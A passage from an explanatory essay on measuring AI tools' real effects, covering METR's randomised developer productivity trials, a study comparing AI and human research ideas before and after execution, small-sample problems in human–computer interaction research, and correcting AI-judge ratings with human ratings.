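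Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and versions of Claude from early 2025.

| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
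| Developers' forecasts | 24% less |
| Developers' estimates after the trial | 20% less |
| Economists' forecasts | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecasts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is therefore only moderately strong, but the whole interval is far from the 20% time saving they believed they had achieved. METR (2025) considers people's poor estimates of AI's effect a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself.

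The measured times came from the developers' own records of how long they spent on each task. On a subset of tasks, the researchers compared these records with screen recordings. The slowdown was 24% in the records and 25% in the recordings, so the developers evidently knew how long they had worked, but they misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody could observe.

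Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so lack of practice may explain the slowdown. But Becker and colleagues report that those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and that leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI. After publication, a second developer realised that they had had more than 100 hours of practice. This developer had been slower with AI, and counting both reduced the apparent benefit of long experience from about 25% to zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long experience helps.

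The AI may have helped in ways other than saving time. Some developers said that working with it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer could have been right to call the AI helpful, even though their estimate of the time saved was wrong.

### How 16 people can give a precise answer

The trial got its precision from randomising tasks instead of people. Every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so a fast developer shortened the times in both conditions. If METR had instead given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, two or three unusually fast people in one group could have determined the result.

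A rough calculation shows how much this helps. It uses the logarithms of the times, because AI is more likely to change a task's length by some percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. Suppose the developers' typical times have a standard deviation of 0.4 on this scale, and one developer's tasks vary around that person's typical time with a standard deviation of 0.6. The 0.4 is invented, while the 0.6 is about what METR's published interval implies. With 15 tasks per developer, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, would be:

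Randomising people: √((0.4² + 0.6²/15) × (1/8 + 1/8)) ≈ 0.21

Randomising tasks, 136 with AI and 110 without: 0.6 × √(1/136 + 1/110) ≈ 0.08

If AI had no effect, a trial that randomised people could easily have shown anything from 34% less time to 52% more. A trial that randomised tasks would usually have shown a result between 14% less and 16% more. METR would have needed about 125 developers to match that precision by randomising people.

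The forecasts made the result more precise still. Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty, so β measures the effect of AI on tasks of equal difficulty, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage change in time. A slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, partly because slightly harder tasks were assigned to that group by chance. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the tasks in the other group. They made these forecasts before the random assignment, so it couldn't have influenced them.

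Adding tasks gives a more precise estimate for these 16 developers, but it doesn't make them more typical of other developers. When Becker and colleagues allowed for the chance of having recruited a different 16, the interval became somewhat wider. The wider interval still assumes that the 16 resemble a random sample of experienced developers, but they were volunteers.

The design also requires tasks that don't affect one another. Fixing one bug with AI rarely changes how long an unrelated bug takes to fix. But once a person's view of a problem has changed, they can't return to the old view and try the same problem without AI, so a study of reframing would need a new problem for each attempt.

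### What the follow-up changed

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

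METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people less willing to do tedious work without AI.

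Randomisation can't fix this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. Suppose AI halves the time for work that would otherwise fill 30% of a developer's week and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but a developer who withholds all the work that AI speeds up will appear to save nothing. METR's overall estimate was a speedup of about 6%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, raised this to 20% by filling in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately generous assumptions.

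Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. Such expectations were much too high in the first trial, but AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the biggest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. The withheld tasks therefore probably benefited more from AI than the others, though perhaps by less than the developers expected.

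Some developers were also now running several AI agents at once, or doing unrelated work while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

Given the follow-up, the 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say by how much. The newer data are no better for testing whether developers judge the effect accurately, so the evidence on that still comes mainly from the 16 developers in the first study.

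People's estimates have meanwhile become much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the project may gain little from it.

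METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents said in at least two answers that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect public work from two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

### Research ideas before and after the work

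A research idea may take months to test. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) examined whether experts could tell from a written proposal how well the research would turn out. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored ideas for getting better answers from language models, some written by human experts and the others by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, assigned at random from topics they knew. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

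| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower than the human ideas on all four, although none of these differences was significant. The clearest result is that scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. For effectiveness, they fell by 1.8 points more (p = 0.003).

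Si and colleagues also analyse all 181 reviews separately, and there the human ideas score significantly higher on most measures. But four or five reviews of the same paper reflect the same strengths and weaknesses, so counting the 43 projects is fairer. The project-level results suggest that a laboratory choosing ideas by their first scores would have favoured the AI's ideas and probably gained no benefit from doing so.

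The first scores also poorly predicted how individual projects would score later. Most correlations between an idea's scores before and after the work were weak, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was negative. With only 24 AI ideas, chance could easily produce correlations between −0.4 and 0.4, so the negative one may mean little. Still, the experts' predicted ratings failed here, as did the screener's guesses about which analogies people would find helpful.

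The reviewers' comments suggest that the ratings changed because reviewers judging a proposal often had to assume that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether there was an improvement. They also noticed problems that few had raised about the proposals, such as missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs.

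The change in scores might instead reflect changes to the ideas. Six of the AI proposals called for people, often experts or native speakers of several languages, to judge the results. The researchers replaced these judges with cheaper automatic scoring, and at least one reviewer then criticised the lack of human judgement. Si and colleagues reply that, without these six, scores for the AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. Even if the changes had explained the whole drop, that would count against the first scores, because an idea that is too expensive to test properly is worse than it looks.

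People working on AI-generated ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical marks for code quality and for how faithfully they had followed the idea, so careless work is an unlikely explanation. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison between human and AI ideas is out of date, but a better model doesn't make it easier for reviewers to predict how an experiment will turn out.

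### When a rating can stand in for a result

Measuring results is slow and expensive, so it would be useful to know when a rating is good enough to use instead. Ratings are most likely to be good enough when the user sees the outcome soon and knows what would have happened without the AI.

Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula to add up a column can check the result against a total they already know, so their judgment that it worked is nearly as good as a test. If they ask for a contract clause, they can immediately rate only how it reads, because they may not find out whether it works until a dispute years later.

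A later follow-up also leaves more time for other things to affect the result. In the advice trial, people could predict fairly well whether they would follow a suggestion, because that depended largely on them, but whether they would feel better weeks later also depended on their job, family and health. An earlier survey doesn't solve this, because the gap in well-being immediately after the conversation had almost disappeared by the last survey.

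In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual times for small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. One sample of people predicted how long the tasks would take, and another, which partly overlapped with the first, did them.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

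People judged their own speed well but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. They overlooked the time it takes to write a request and read the reply. On the easier tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone.

Experience with AI didn't correct the mistake. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two without it. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. They had seen how long the tasks took with AI but not how long they took without it.

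METR's developers gave almost the same estimate of AI's effect on their speed after the trial as before it, even though they saw each task finished, usually within hours, and worked both with AI and without it. One reason may be that a single developer's task times varied too much to learn from. With eight tasks done with AI and seven without, and the same spread of times as before, chance alone could make AI appear to save 46% of the time or add 84%, so even a developer with a perfect memory couldn't have detected a slowdown of 19%.

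On average, the developers' errors leaned heavily in AI's favour. Random errors would have tended to cancel out, so the developers probably fell back on their prior expectations, which their own experience was too noisy to contradict. A comparison therefore helps only if the tasks are similar enough, or the difference large enough, for a person to notice the difference.

The developers were wrong about whether AI saved time overall, but their forecasts identified the tasks on which it did the least harm. A manager could sensibly use such forecasts to decide which work to try with AI first, while measuring the time saved separately.

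A correlation between ratings and results is not enough to justify using ratings in place of results. In the advice trial, people who had followed the advice rated it higher and had better well-being scores. The same was true of people who had followed suggestions about hobbies, and the randomized comparison showed no lasting difference between the two kinds of conversation. A company that saw only the figures for advice might conclude, without enough evidence, that it could track well-being by asking users whether the advice had made them feel better.

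A better check is to randomly assign people to different versions of a tool, collect both ratings and results, and see whether the version with higher ratings also gets better results. If it does in several trials, the company has good reason to rely on ratings for similar users and work. Such checks are rare. When METR published its survey, its own trial with 16 developers was the only study it knew of that had collected both productivity estimates and experimental results from the same people.

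## What small numbers of people and outputs can establish

The 16 developers in METR's study each did about 15 tasks, but in most small studies of AI tools, each person tries a tool once or twice and then rates it. Such a study can work very well for finding out what confuses people about the tool but be almost useless for judging whether it is better than the previous version.

### How small the usual study is

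Much of the research on how people use AI tools appears at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on language models from its 2020 to 2024 proceedings. In 139 of them, the researchers admitted some doubt about the validity of their own results, often because they had few participants or the participants were too much alike. The review recorded only these admissions and did not judge the studies themselves, so the count measures how common the worry is, not how many results are wrong. The admissions are also of limited use to readers, because knowing that a sample was small doesn't tell them whether the true effect might be half the published one or zero.

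Small samples were common at CHI long before these models existed. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, reviewed every paper from the 2014 conference and found that the most common number of participants was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, found higher medians for 2019 to 2023, with 50 people in comparisons between groups and 28.5 in studies where each person tried every condition. But they counted only papers with statistical tests and usable effect sizes, while Caine also counted interviews and observation, so the difference doesn't prove that samples have grown.

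A recent study, *Thinkink* (Payandeh, Vogel and Zhao, 2026), had even fewer participants. The researchers built a tool for people who think by writing and sketching with a pen. They work on a tablet, and a language model answers on the same page in handwriting and drawings. Six people tried an early version, and ten people, including five of the original six, tried a redesigned one. When asked whether the tool had helped them generate explanations or information they hadn't considered, the first group gave an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 and the second gave 4.3. The researchers printed the higher average in bold, without a confidence interval or a statistical test.

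Readers can work out the individual answers to this question from the published averages, medians and spreads. The six people gave 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the ten gave seven 4s and three 5s. Without the two people who answered 2, the first group would have averaged 4.25. One of the six didn't come back, and readers can't tell whether that person was one of those two. If no one had been in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference between their averages would run from about −0.5 to 2.1 points.

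The second group's average ratings were higher on ten of the 11 questions that both groups answered, but the same few people answered all 11, so one generous newcomer could have raised every average. The five who returned had also seen the researchers act on their complaints and may have wanted to be kind. The summary scores are even harder to compare because the second group answered extra questions. Its score for the interface was 0.36 points higher than the first group's, but only 0.21 points higher on the four questions they shared. For the model's answers, the extra questions made the improvement look smaller.

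### How many people it takes to find a difference

A study's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They often express an effect's size as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If helpfulness ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a *d* of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by half a point. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

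With n people in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the averages by √(2/n) standard deviations, which is its standard error. A difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to clear that bar, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So *d* must equal 2.8 × √(2/n), and rearranging gives:

n per group = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

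Because *d* is squared, an effect half as big takes four times as many people to detect.

| True effect (d) | People per group for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 12 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 47% |

Ortloff and colleagues put typical small, medium and large effects in comparisons between groups at CHI at 0.22, 0.44 and 1.09. A study with their median sample of 50, split into two groups of 25, would detect the medium effect only about a third of the time. Few researchers seem to have checked this in advance. Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI used a power analysis.

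*Sample size calculations*, an article in the medical journal Open Heart, reasonably objects that such calculations look precise but rest on guesses about the likely effect and the spread of scores. When good data are lacking, it recommends following norms drawn from large numbers of earlier studies of the same type. That would work badly in a field where the most common sample size was 12. Caine, who collected the norms for CHI, warned against relying on them alone, because common use doesn't make a sample size right.

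*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) justifies its sample size with both a power calculation and a comparison to other studies. The calculation gave a minimum of 37 people in one group and 30 in the other, and each group had 50. The paper also describes its total of 100 as well above the median sample size at CHI, which it gives as 20, although Caine's figure was 18. Only the power calculation is relevant to whether the study could have detected a weak preference.

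Researchers can base their sample size on the smallest effect that would matter instead of guessing the likely effect. For example, a driving school might decide that a study plan isn't worth paying for unless it raises ratings by at least half a point.

### Why small studies exaggerate what they find

A study with low power will probably miss a real effect. If it does find one, it will usually overestimate its size.

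With 12 people per group, the standard error of the difference between group means is 0.41 standard deviations, so only a difference of about 0.8 or more is significant. If an AI tool really improves people's work by 0.2 standard deviations, any study of this size that reports a significant improvement must overstate it at least fourfold. The researchers need not have done anything wrong, because they could find a significant improvement only if chance pushed the difference far above its true value. Roughly one in ten significant results would wrongly show the tool making people's work worse.

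Ortloff and colleagues found that CHI papers with smaller samples tended to report larger effects. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.29 for comparisons between groups and −0.24 for comparisons within people. Exaggerated effects in small studies may explain this pattern, but there are other possible causes. Researchers who have good reason to expect a large effect can sensibly recruit fewer people, and some papers give effect sizes only for their significant results.

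The danger is greatest when researchers use a pilot study to plan a larger one. If the pilot found an effect of 0.8, the formula gives 25 people per group. If the true effect is 0.4, they need 100 per group. With only 25, they have less than a 30% chance of detecting the effect and may wrongly conclude that the pilot was a fluke.

### Many answers from few people, and many people judging few outputs

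Researchers who can recruit only a few people often collect many answers from each. Suppose seven people each rate 27 answers, the numbers of people and answers in Sood and colleagues' study. A generous person tends to be generous throughout, so the 189 ratings contain less information than ratings from 189 different people. The *design effect* measures how much less:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

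Here m is the number of ratings per person, and ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 26 × 0.3 = 8.8. Dividing 189 by 8.8 leaves the equivalent of about 21 independent ratings. Even if each person rated thousands of answers, the equivalent number of independent ratings could not exceed 7 / 0.3, or about 23.

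Sample-size calculations can easily overlook the correlation between repeated responses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a calculation that called for 796 responses per condition and assumed they were independent, although the study used repeated responses. The paper calls the figure approximate, and its final analysis accounted for the repeats. But the error from assuming independence can be large. If every question had produced three responses with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect would have been 2, and estimating each condition's average with the planned precision would have taken twice as many responses.

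Having too few outputs also limits a study, however many people judge them. Suppose 1,000 learners rate five study plans from one AI tool and five from another. The learners can establish very precisely how good those ten plans are. But each tool could write thousands of other plans, and the five from one tool may happen to be better than its usual plans. If a tool's plans vary in quality with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between the tools is uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. Recruiting a million learners wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, but rating 50 plans from each tool would cut it to about 0.2 points.

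The number of tasks also limits how far a study's results generalize. Shin and colleagues had 280 designers but only three design problems. If the benefit of AI varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over three problems would be uncertain by about 0.34 either way as an estimate for design problems in general, which is more than the uncertainty from the number of designers. AI may help with some kinds of problem that weren't among the three.

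Sometimes a small number of items is enough. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares labels that people wrote for concepts in a language model with labels from an automatic process. In a simulation that accounted for repeated ratings, the estimated statistical power was above 99% with about 20 fully rated concepts. However, the simulation assumed that the true difference equaled the observed one, so if chance inflated the observed difference, it also inflated the estimated power. The paper also notes that the result supports the overall comparison but doesn't validate any individual label.

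### When nobody reports harm

Suppose none of 110 people, the number whose answers Ding and colleagues analysed, reports any harm from using an AI tool. The harm rate could still be above zero. To find a plausible upper limit, researchers can look for the rate p at which a run of 110 harmless cases would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.7%

When no participant reports harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is roughly 3 divided by the number of participants. A rate of 2.7% would mean 27,000 people harmed among a million users. With only seven participants, the exact upper limit would be 35%, so "no participant reported harm" would be compatible with harm to more than a third of users. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 participants with no reported cases, and even then the calculation covers only harm that people notice and report.

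### One striking result among twenty

A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If researchers run 20 independent tests on a tool that has no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. They may run 20 tests without realising it, for example by analysing five rating questions for everyone and then separately for novices, experts and people who finished early.

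The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This makes effects harder to detect, so the study needs more people. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), three comparisons within each group lowered the threshold from 5% to 1.7%. Detecting a medium effect with 80% power then required 38 people, compared with about 27 for a single one-sided comparison.

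*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows the risk of making many comparisons with few outputs. Arawjo wrote eight versions of a prompt that told a small language model how to sort customer-support messages, and tested them all on 120 messages. He then repeatedly drew 20 of the messages at random to see what someone with only those 20 would have concluded. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt would have been a mistake 43% of the time.

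Eight prompts make 28 pairs to compare. Arawjo's software, evalstats, widens the intervals to allow for this, and at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference in only 0.6% of the draws. This correction can help keep researchers from announcing a false winner, but with it the software could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws. Increasing the sample to 80 messages raised that to 97%.

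### What a handful of people can show

One case is enough to prove that something can happen. If one participant loses an hour's work because a tool has no undo button, the researchers can fix the problem without estimating how many users it affects.

Trials of this kind are good at finding common problems. The formula for the any-flag rate, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that at least one of n participants runs into a problem that affects a share p of users:

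| Share of users affected | 6 participants | 12 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 25% | 82% | 97% | over 99% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 96% |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 26% |

The six people who tried the early version of Payandeh and colleagues' pen-based tool couldn't tell when they were just taking notes and when the model was treating their writing as a request. They wanted to undo mistakes, some of the model's answers vanished before they could use them, and plain text was a poor way to show equations. The redesign separated note-taking from requests and added a history of past answers and proper mathematical notation. These reported problems support the redesign far better than the averages from six and ten people do.

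The table's figures hold only if the participants resemble the eventual users and researchers notice every problem a participant has. The table also can't be used to estimate how common a problem is from the number of participants who had it. If three of six people have trouble with a menu, the share of users who would have trouble could be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

Interviews can also reveal how something happens, which ratings can't. The new version of the tool had buttons on both sides of the screen so that people could use both hands. Some used only their right hand, and said that reaching across to the left gave them a short pause to think. A questionnaire would probably have missed this. Only a few people reported it, but another researcher could test it by moving the buttons.

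Qualitative researchers, who rely on what people say and do rather than on statistics, have a principled defence of small samples. They aim to learn what kinds of experience people have, and a power calculation doesn't apply without a statistical test. Many instead interview until *saturation*, the point at which further participants add nothing new. Caine recommends reporting how the researchers judged that they had reached it. She also rejects the idea that a study becomes worthless below some fixed number of people. Each extra participant adds some value, though later ones usually add less. She argues that reviewers sometimes call a sample too small because they dislike a paper and can't say why.

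Her case is strong for new technology, where a first study may have only a few prototypes and little money. But saturation is hard to demonstrate. Ortloff and colleagues used it when they examined how researchers interpret effect sizes. They stopped after five papers in a row contained no new approach, then checked five more. By then they had read 67 papers, so they are unlikely to have missed a common approach. Stopping after 12 interviews is much riskier, because a concern shared by one user in ten has a 28% chance of not coming up in any of them.

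Saturation also applies only to the kind of people interviewed. The pen-based tool began with a discussion among 12 people from one human–computer interaction lab. If the last few had said nothing new, that would have shown little about what schoolteachers or architects want.

The defence of small qualitative samples fails when researchers use them to make quantitative claims. A dozen interviews can show that those participants found a tool helpful, but they can't supply the comparison needed to claim that it is more helpful than its predecessor.

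### Getting more from few people

Having each person try both tools is usually the easiest improvement, because differences between generous and strict raters then cancel out, as differences between fast and slow developers did in METR's trial. If people's ratings of the two tools have a correlation of 0.5, the study needs only about 8/d² people in total, which for a medium effect (d = 0.5) is 32 people instead of 128.

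Experiments with these designs had an average of 17 people in 2014, which is enough to detect large effects but not medium ones. Caine calculates that 17 people give a power of 0.49 for a large effect, but by the usual definitions for paired comparisons, that is the power for a medium effect, and the power for a large one is about 0.87. The order of the tools should vary from person to person, since people may rate whatever comes second more highly, as they did with the analogies. Studies of reframing also need a new problem for each attempt.

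When a small study finds a promising pattern, researchers should run a *preregistered* follow-up, publishing their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before collecting new data. If the pattern was one striking result among 20, the follow-up tests only that result, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The first study probably overestimated the effect, so they should plan for a smaller one.

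Publishing an interval with every estimate takes almost no effort. An interval would have shown readers of the Thinkink paper that the new version might have been two points better or half a point worse. Intervals also let researchers combine studies. If four studies with 12 people per group each have a standard error of 0.41, pooling them halves it to 0.20. It would still take about 33 such studies to match one with 400 people per group.

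Researchers in human–computer interaction rarely pool results across studies. Kay, Nelson and Hekler (2016), in *Researcher-Centered Design of Statistics*, searched a large library of computing papers and found only 56 meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier results) in the field, three of them at CHI. They propose using Bayesian statistics, which lets researchers start from what earlier studies found and update it with their own data. This makes sense if the studies tested the same thing, but there is little to combine when researchers each build a new tool and ask their own questions.

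Repeating a study of a language model can also be impossible. Of the 146 papers in Pang and colleagues' review that involved prompting a model, 59 didn't publish the prompts. Most of the reviewed papers used OpenAI's closed models, which the company can change or withdraw.

Pooling small studies doesn't help if researchers publish only their significant results. If the true effect is 0.2 but every published study, with 12 people per group, found a benefit of at least 0.8, the pooled estimate will also be at least 0.8. Adding more studies selected this way would make that estimate look more certain without correcting it.

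### Using an AI judge to stretch human ratings

An AI model can rate thousands of outputs for very little money. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) treats this as a way to increase statistical power. In its example, a study with 100 people has a 52% chance of detecting a small effect. By the same formula, 400 responses from a model would raise that to about 98%. The gain is real only if the model's answers centre on the same value as people's would. If they are slightly off, adding more responses makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

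Arawjo recommends correcting an AI judge's ratings with a small set of human ratings, using a method called *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 study plans an average of 4.1 out of 5. Driving instructors rate 50 of the plans, chosen at random, and give them an average of 3.6. The AI judge gave the same 50 an average of 4.0, so it overrates plans by about 0.4. Subtracting this from 4.1 gives a corrected average of 3.7. The interval around that average is wider when the gap between the judge's and instructors' ratings varies more from plan to plan. The full method also gives the AI judge's ratings less weight when they predict human ratings badly.

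The value of the AI judge depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between its ratings and the human ones (a different ρ from the one in the design effect):

effective human ratings = N_human / (1 − ρ² × (1 − N_human / N_total))

With 50 human ratings, 1,000 plans and a ρ² of 0.4, this comes to 50 / 0.62, or about 81 human ratings. The AI judge's 1,000 ratings are therefore worth about 31 extra human ones, or about 66 if ρ² is 0.6. Arawjo advises a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. He also recommends at least 30 human ratings per condition, and evalstats reports no corrected results for fewer than 15.

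Arawjo's simulations suggest that researchers need the correction even when their AI judge agrees well with people, which is when many skip it. For 1-to-5 ratings, uncorrected tests produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers would normally call almost perfect. For yes-or-no judgements, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one case the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

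Large random errors lower a judge's agreement with people, but they also make any small bias harder to detect. When a judge makes few random errors, it agrees well with people, and even a slight preference for longer answers can produce a significant difference between two tools. The exact rates depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, though a preference for long answers is well documented in real AI judges.

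He illustrates the correction with invented data about a tool that gives feedback after practice job interviews. A new version gives plainer, shorter feedback, and its true improvement is 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. Scores from an AI judge that favours longer feedback show no clear difference (−0.08, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98), even though the judge's agreement with human ratings is 0.83. With 15 human ratings per version, the corrected estimate is an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Real human ratings would be messier, and the method works properly only if researchers choose the outputs for human rating at random and don't adjust the AI judge on those outputs.

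The correction makes up for having few rated outputs, but not for having few raters. If one instructor rates all 50 plans, the AI judge is corrected towards that instructor's taste as if it were the truth. Even a corrected AI judge can't replace ratings from people using the outputs, because it doesn't use them itself.
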